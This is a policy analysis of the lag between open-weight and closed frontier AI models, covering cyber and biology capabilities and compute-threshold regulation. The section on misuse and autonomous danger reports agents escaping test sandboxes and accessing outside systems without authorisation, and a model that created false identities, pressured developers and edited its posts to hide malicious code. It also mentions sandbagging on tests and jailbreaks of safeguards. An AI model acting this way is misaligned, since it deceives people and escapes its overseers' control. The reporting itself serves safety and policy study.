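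China's government has its own interest in open release. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that wide adoption of Chinese open models could let China set technical standards. Open models also make AI cheaper to use in Chinese factories, which then produce data for improving later models.

Companies can change their minds about releasing weights. Baidu switched to open weights with ERNIE 4.5 after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6. If Meta had released the weights, open models might have been up to three months further ahead.

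A single developer releasing its weights is enough to keep the lag short. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came out two weeks before K2.6 and scores 1.7 points lower. If Moonshot had not released K2.6's weights, open-weight models would have lost at most about six weeks of progress. The lag would grow much longer only if nearly all the leading open developers stopped releasing weights.

Rising costs could cause that. At the prices estimated earlier, a training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute will cost $8–10 billion in September 2028. A follower that needs a tenth of the compute would still pay up to $1 billion, as much as Moonshot or DeepSeek now earns in a year. A company that spends that much on one model has a strong reason to charge for it.

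### Would faster scaling lengthen the lag?

If leaders and followers both speed up, the lag shortens because followers cover the same gap in compute sooner. With a 16-fold gap and no copying, the formula gives a lag of 13 months when effective compute grows 13-fold a year, but just under ten months when it grows 30-fold.

The lag grows when only the leaders speed up, which is the more likely case. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year. According to ServerNews, IFP expects China's compute to grow by a factor of 1.9, from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. If the leading US and Chinese laboratories grow at those respective rates, the gap in compute doubles every year, which adds about three and a half months to the lag.

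New restrictions could widen the gap further. The US Commerce Department has made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips abroad. IFP had expected these rentals to provide 2.8 million of the 8.8 million. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. The table shows what the formula predicts if overseas rentals and distillation both stop completely and other growth continues at the same rates.

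| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation and foreign chips remain available | 6.5 months | 10 months | 13 to 14 months |
| Both disappear at once | 14 months | 18 months | 22 months |

Even in the second row, the lag stays just below two years until the end of 2028, by which time Suleyman's five-year forecast period will have ended. The calculation concerns Chinese models, so an American company could shorten the open-weight lag at any time by publishing a frontier model's weights.

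Neither source is likely to disappear completely. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers and sell their users' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives little protection in programming, because customers can still see the code it writes and the commands it runs. A trailing developer can test that code and train on what works.

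China will also make more of its own chips. The bank UBS thinks domestic suppliers could provide nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The total supply may still be small, however. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that DeepSeek plans a data centre of about one gigawatt with Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. They said it could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

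People who expect a longer lag also point to the use of AI in AI research. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, so its lead in ability could grow even if its lead in compute stays the same. Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but the calculation above gives a similar range.

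ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, the lag might stay much the same, because their followers would have nothing newer to learn from during that time. This contradicts the common fear that a slower America would lose its lead, but it depends on copying being as important as IFP believes.

Chip restrictions have begun to affect Chinese developers. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware says the lag could be nine months if the measures against distillation also work. The models released so far may owe much to chips and data that Chinese companies obtained earlier. The models they train in 2027 will show more clearly how much open developers depended on those chips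 and data.

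## When dangerous capabilities become widely available

The general lag gives only a rough idea of when a particular dangerous ability will spread. Open models may be close behind the frontier on one kind of task and far behind on another, and an attack that costs $100,000 to run is out of reach for most people even when the weights are free. A better estimate adds three terms:

A = D + L + P

D is the date on which a closed model first shows the ability. L is the open-weight lag for that kind of task. P is any further wait until the people in question can afford to run the open model. Adding L and P to D gives A, the date at which the ability becomes widely available.

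Suppose an attack costs $20,000 in model use when a closed model can first carry it out, and the attackers have $1,000. If open models take seven months to catch up and the price falls 13-fold a year, the attack costs about $4,500 when the open weights are released. The attackers then have to wait another seven months for the price to fall to $1,000, so P is seven months. If the attack had cost $4,000 at the start, they could afford it as soon as the weights were released, and P would be zero.

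The estimate depends heavily on the test used to set D, because a model can pass a test of an ability long before a criminal could rely on it. The estimate also covers only when people gain access to the capability. An attacker also needs a motive, a vulnerable target and, in biology, a laboratory.

### What closed models could do by April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

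The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the first version AISI tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. The later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

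These networks are easier targets than those of a well-run company. They have no defensive software or staff watching for intruders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also starts with the intruder already inside. AISI said its results did not show how the models would perform against defended systems.

Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Ten experts at the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when they also gave it the source code.

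### The open-weight lag in cyber

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open models with older closed ones. The first part of the analysis covers 70 short tasks, each testing one skill. Every model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

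The gap was wider on The Last Ones. GLM 5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier on cyber tasks even when it was released. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM 5.2 better than V4-Pro.

AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them. When a model gets stuck, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The estimate may be slightly unfair to the open models, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the closed models that the open ones matched were all older than Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump to Mythos Preview as quickly.

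Cost is no obstacle at this level. At list prices, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained GLM 5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's own tests, summarised in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model was slightly better than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. It completed 130 exploit-building tasks in a six-hour test, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

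Anthropic compared GLM 5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a benchmark of flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to mean much. GLM 5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks on which GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.6 had always failed.

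Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter rules on Chinese AI, so its account needs outside support, and there is some. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM 5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested GLM 5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open model, and that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Counting from then, open models lagged closed ones by eight months.

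Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's combined index. Six to seven months before August 2026 is January or February, before Mythos Preview. So GLM 5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview on some exploit-building tasks but not in cyber as a whole.

Some of GLM 5.3's success may also have come from memory. In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker can use remembered code too, but the results may exaggerate how well the model would do with a program it has never seen.

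### The Firefox test

Epoch AI's test of GLM 5.3 in October 2026 avoids much of that problem. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before sending them to users. During this "patch gap", anyone who recognises a fix can work out the flaw it repairs while most users still have it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM 5.3 could do this alone. The Firefox versions used were current from 17 September to 26 October, and the model came out in August, so it is very unlikely to have learned the fixes in training.

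The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public information available at the time, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and gave no further help. The model had to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or log in to websites as the victim. Everything ran offline.

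GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions, for about $1,000 each. Each version took 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Versions were current for only about a week on average, but an attacker would still have had several days if the fixes appeared early enough.

In all six successes, however, the model also rediscovered and used the same unpublished flaw, so the successes are not independent. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The test shows that GLM 5.3 could reliably repeat an attack while that flaw existed, but not how often it would succeed against later versions, where it would have to find another flaw.

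Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome and failed, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that better prompting or a stronger model might change this. Anthropic had more success with Chrome on an easier task. It gave GLM 5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours, cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. Such an attack works only on people who have not installed the fixes.

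### Do these tests measure the same ability?

AISI, Anthropic and Epoch AI all tested hacking, but a model could do well on one of their tests and fail another.

| Test | Where the attack begins | What the model must do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | A set problem | Use one skill at a time | Planning a whole attack |
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | Link 32 steps across about 20 computers | Getting in, and evading defenders |
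| Chrome benchmark | Flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine | Build a working exploit | Reaching a victim |
| Epoch AI's Firefox test | Public changes to the source code | Find usable flaws and build a page that reads a visitor's files | Attracting visitors, going further into a network and avoiding detection |

The Firefox test ends roughly where The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, begins, so it can't show that an open model has matched Mythos Preview's performance in that network. A serious attack on a company may require both breaking into a computer and moving through the network, but many crimes require only one of these, such as stealing passwords from the first computer.

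For exploit building, the method gives April 2026 as D. The lag is four to seven months and the cost is low enough for P to be zero, so open models should have reached that level between August and November 2026. GLM 5.3 fits this estimate, at least for browsers.

With a lag of seven to ten months, the ability to attack whole networks would become widely available between November 2026 and February 2027. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open developers keep to that trend instead of repeating the jump, this would happen in June 2027 or later.

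### Biology

Suleyman's example of a dangerous capability was helping someone engineer a more transmissible virus. He told 80,000 Hours that a model could coach that person on where to get equipment and what to do when laboratory work went wrong. He added that much of the knowledge is already on the web, so the risk from a model depends on how much it adds.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to language models and the other with only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material.

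The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing the whole sequence. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five in the group without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. But none of these differences was statistically significant.

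With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the increase roughly 70% of the time. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

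The participants also used models from mid-2025. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public, so the result is a poor guide to how much Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra could help a novice.

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because well-resourced groups already have laboratories and trained staff, and a model may save experts time even if it does little for people with no experience growing cells.

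Making a biological weapon with a model's help takes laboratory skill, and hacking has no equivalent requirement. A model can write an exploit, run it, see that it failed and try again within minutes. In biology, somebody has to do the work by hand, and a mistake may not show for days. The novices struggled with this work even though the researchers gave them a place to do it. An attacker would also have to obtain materials without attracting attention. Many companies that make DNA to order, though not all, screen both the sequences and the customers. Even after producing a pathogen, the attacker would have to make enough of it, keep it alive and spread it.

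Suleyman thought developers could leave hazardous biology out of a model's training data and that users would then find it hard to put back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then trying to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities.

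This supports Suleyman, with two reservations. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web or read scientific papers may get around the filter. The models were also tiny by current standards. A model with a trillion parameters might work out some of what its developer had removed, and a determined group could train it for much longer.

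Filtering at least seems harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Wiblin's original view, that users could easily strip the safety training from published weights, has held up better than Suleyman's. AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and Anthropic made a version of GLM 5.3 that refused less but still did most of its normal tasks. Attackers may not need to modify the model. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards with simple methods in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests.

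The dating method gives much weaker results for biology than for cyber:

| Ability | First shown by a closed model | Lag | Estimated date for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building browser exploits | April 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Attacking a whole simulated network | April 2026 | 7 to 10 months | November 2026 to February 2027, or later |
| Helping well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons | June 2026 | 6 to 10 months | December 2026 to April 2027 |
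| Enabling novices to complete the laboratory work | Not yet shown | Unknown | None |

The lag in the third row comes from general benchmarks. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The lag in biology could be longer if small models store fewer rare facts or if developers filter their data. The date also depends on Anthropic having judged its own model correctly.

### From capability to harm

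If these abilities are spreading, attacks should eventually increase. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman found no detectable increase since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

That is reassuring about sudden, widespread harm to individuals, but a poll can easily miss a smaller rise. Cybercrime is already so common that a new cause is hard to see. Consumer Reports surveyed nearly 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 and found that 90% had encountered a digital scam or cyberattack and 17% had lost money to one, according to CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*. With two polls of 1,000 people each, a share of about 17% would have to rise by more than three percentage points, or about eight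 million American adults, for the change to be statistically significant.

The polls are also weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do without restrictions. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 but blocks more requests, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026). Anthropic also shut the model down in June, so attackers had less time to use it than the dates of the polls suggest.

GLM 5.3 came out only about a month before the September poll. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims may not discover a theft for months. The poll also asked adults about their own lives, so it would miss attacks on hospitals, companies or governments that respondents didn't know about. A poll in 2027 would be a fairer test of what open models have changed.

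Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the share Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI for preparation such as writing malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

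The study also suggests that AI is narrowing the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. This fits Suleyman's warning that AI would let individuals do things that once took expert teams. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could examine in detail, and the company devised the risk ratings. Better detection of serious attackers could explain part of the increase, and attackers who used a technique did not necessarily succeed with it.

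Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 data breaches found that attackers now get in most often by exploiting vulnerabilities. These accounted for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen passwords and other credentials, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Nearly all of those breaches must have happened before Mythos Preview, so attackers were already relying on the kind of flaw that the new models are good at finding.

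### The defenders' head start

Defenders can use the open-weight lag only if they get the closed model first. Anthropic tried to arrange this with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google so they could look for flaws in important software. The programme grew to about 200 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, including 271 in an early build of Firefox and one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

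Public disclosures of vulnerabilities also surged. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later raised the old record from about 440 to about 490, which would make the increase roughly threefold if the June figure stayed the same. It also noted that more people had become interested in looking for flaws, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

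Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's developer fixes it and users install the fix. Defenders had about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM 5.3. That may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but phones, routers and factory equipment often take much longer to update. Fixing flaws faster also creates more patch gaps, the periods when a Glasswing partner has published a fix but its users haven't received it. During that time, an attacker with an open model can use the fix to work out where the flaw is.

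Firefox shows the value and limits of early access. Mozilla fixed the flaw that Epoch AI reported before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the model found that flaw months after defenders with Mythos Preview had discovered 271 others, so even a well-examined program can have serious weaknesses. Epoch AI urges developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws.

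Open models help defenders too. Z.ai says it has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. A small company that would never be invited to join Glasswing can run GLM 5.3 on its own code without sending that code to anyone. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends largely on who acts first, and many small organisations have nobody whose job is to find and fix vulnerabilities.

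### Misuse and autonomous danger

Suleyman expected AI systems to become dangerous by themselves in about a decade, and people to misuse them well before then. The banned Claude accounts show that misuse was common by 2025, but several of the most striking cyber incidents of 2026 did not involve a criminal.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no network, but the internet connection was open, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*, a Ukrainian report.

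The same report describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a developer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and began preparing another identity. AISI recorded 19 potentially dangerous actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, and AISI said it had never seen a model behave like this towards real people.

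Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more incidents in October, in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff. Another company, Trajectory Labs, was evaluating the agents at the time. The agents did not reach any private data.

These incidents fall well short of the loss of human control that Suleyman had in mind. The agents of 2026 were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them, but using methods that nobody had authorised. Testers had often removed the usual safeguards and asked the agents to hack. AISI described its test conditions as deliberately permissive, and both developers said those conditions did not reflect normal use.

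Still, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the ability to use any tool and make decisions without human oversight would be a sign that the danger he put ten years away might arrive sooner. By that test, the incidents should shorten his estimate. He was right that misuse would come first, but he expected it to take much longer for unauthorised action by AI systems to become a practical problem. The order is harder to judge than it looks, though, because criminals don't disclose successful misuse the way AI companies have disclosed their accidents.

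Open release combines the two dangers. When Irregular told GLM 5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. Someone who uses such a model for a small theft could start an attack that goes further than they intended. Anthropic can respond to bad behaviour by training a better model and withdrawing the old one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 breaks out of test environments less. Z.ai can also improve its next model, but it can't withdraw GLM 5.3, which it released openly.

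## What growing compute does to rules and access controls

Nobody can withdraw a published model, so a rule meant to prevent its misuse has to apply before release. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A developer can estimate this compute before training, using the number of chips and the length of the run.

### How a compute threshold works

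A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model. The first to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump has since revoked the order, but three later laws also use compute thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Other tests | Main duties |
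|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can add or exempt models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
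| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | The same revenue test | Similar to California's, from January 2027 |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain why compute appeals to regulators. Training compute roughly tracks a model's abilities, and a cloud company can check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets. A developer can stay below a regulatory threshold by training with less compute, but usually gets a weaker model. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

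The numbers themselves have a weaker basis. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower figure. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ because no publicly known model had used that much compute. It was about five times what GPT-4 used in training. The administration wanted to learn about each new generation of models as it arrived, since nobody knew what they would be able to do.

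### More models above the threshold

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest run and assumes that other models will be spread below it much as they have been since 2010.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
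|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch counts only notable models, and it treats a model and the later versions built on it as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

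Far fewer than 30 models are publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra bring the total to four. GPT-4.5 might be a fifth. The list gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but others estimate that OpenAI used ten times GPT-4's compute, which would put it over 2 × 10²⁶.

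The true number must be higher, because Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the training compute of their largest models. But developers held back from very large runs in 2025, so a total near Epoch's conservative figure of ten seems more likely than 30.

Growth in the number of models above a compute threshold matters less if the duties on their developers are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when a company only has to register its model, a badly placed threshold causes, at worst, some unnecessary paperwork. Checking the safety tests of 200 models would be much harder, and Hooker notes that governments are already short of technical staff. American laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with high revenue. This limits the work because a few such companies will probably train many of the 200 models.

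### Dangerous abilities below the threshold

Better methods cause a more serious problem. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a dangerous ability, a developer t years later can reach the same ability with about:

10²⁶ / aᵗ FLOP

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 10²⁵ after 2.1 years and to 10²⁴ after 4.2 years. If it improves tenfold a year, these drops take one year and two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

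This has already happened with general ability. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold for general models in the table. Yet it scores slightly higher on the ECI than Grok 4, which is above all of them. GPT-5 would also be below the American thresholds if Epoch's speculative estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right.

Distillation makes the gap harder to close. The AI Act's guidance counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this adds very little to the total. About four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Even a teacher model that used a trillion parameters for each token would need only 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate them, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Counting the compute used to train the teacher would make a large difference, but a developer that copies a rival's model often can't know that figure. Modifying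 a published model also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

A general compute threshold can miss specialised biological tools. Heim and Koessler report that these tools need about 100 times less training compute than general models, and that data quality matters much more for them. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for them, but DeepMind's AlphaFold used only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousand times less.

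**Inference compute.** A threshold for training also ignores how much compute people use when they run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP performs like a 10²⁶ model if its user spends about 27 times more on inference. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which would perform nearly as well as a 10²⁷ model. He warns that many methods stop helping long before that point, and that the benefit is greatest on tasks with checkable answers, which often include hacking.

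Adding inference compute to the threshold would change what the law regulates, because training compute is a fixed property of a model while inference compute depends on each user. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he thinks this would make the rules less clear. The lower threshold would probably cover Kimi K2.5.

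Ord was less accurate about how training would develop. He considered a future where pre-training stayed near GPT-4's scale, but Astra's run was much larger. Heim and Koessler made the opposite mistake when they advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later stages usually added about 1% to total compute. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, so California and the EU were right to include later training.

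### Scharre's projections

In March 2024, Scharre projected how the effect of a 10²⁶ compute threshold would change over time. He assumed that compute for the largest training runs would double every seven months, chips' performance per dollar every 2.1 years, and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months.

| Projection from 2024 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The first run above 10²⁶ FLOP comes in early 2024 | Grok-3 passed it in February 2025 |
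| The largest run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 | Astra took roughly 7 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Training compute reaches 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s | Now most likely between mid-2028 and early 2029 |
| Matching a 10²⁶ model of 2024 costs about $10 million by 2026 | Kimi K2.5 cost roughly $9 million in compute and matched Grok 4, a larger and newer model |

He was about right on the size of the largest runs, but abilities have spread faster than he expected. This weakens one of his arguments for leaving the threshold at 10²⁶. He estimated that better methods would take about five years to let a 10²⁶ run match a 10²⁸ model of the late 2020s, so a fixed threshold would cover models of that ability until then.

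Five months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. At Scharre's rate, an 11-fold saving takes 29 months. Copying from stronger models may explain much of the difference, but a regulator would have to deal with the model either way.

Scharre wrote that regulators could lower the threshold if models at 10²⁶ FLOP proved dangerous, because later models would reach the same abilities with less compute, or raise it if they wanted to watch only frontier models. He did not recommend one option over the other. He advised governments to build the rules before serious harm occurred, and to pair limits on chips with limits on finished models, such as export controls on the weights.

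### Using the threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, and would base most safety measures on the results. The AI Act mostly works this way. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users.

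A compute threshold works well as a filter for models above it, since harmless ones can earn an exemption. It helps less with models such as Kimi K2.5 that fall below it. A regulator would have to notice such a model by other means, perhaps after its release. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025.

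**Thresholds relative to the frontier.** A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that this would capture a steady 14 to 16 models, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Hooker proposes a similar threshold, adjusted automatically each year to cover a set percentage of new models. Either would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But with Astra as the largest run, the tenfold threshold would be about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 times what Kimi K2.5 used. A model that can build browser exploits also remains dangerous after larger models appear, so a relative threshold could stop covering it just as more people learn to make such models.

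**Revenue tests.** Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. A company would then stay in scope even if it found a more efficient training method. But a revenue test can miss a startup that has raised a lot of money but earns little. Inflection had raised more than $1 billion by September 2023, when it was still building its business around a new chatbot.

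California and New York impose their heavier duties only on companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A company that meets only the compute test has the lighter duties, and one whose models all stay below 10²⁶ FLOP has none, however much it earns. Moonshot's annualised revenue is about $1 billion, but Kimi K2.5 used only one-seventeenth of the compute needed to meet the test.

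**Capability tests** measure something much closer to the risk, but a regulator can't run them until at least part of the training is complete. The tests also can't easily prove that an ability is absent. For example, Epoch AI failed to get a Chrome exploit out of GLM 5.3, but a better prompt might produce one. Heim and Koessler add that a developer could choose convenient tests, or a model could deliberately perform badly. Hooker suggests an index that combines several measures, so that a mistake in one matters less.

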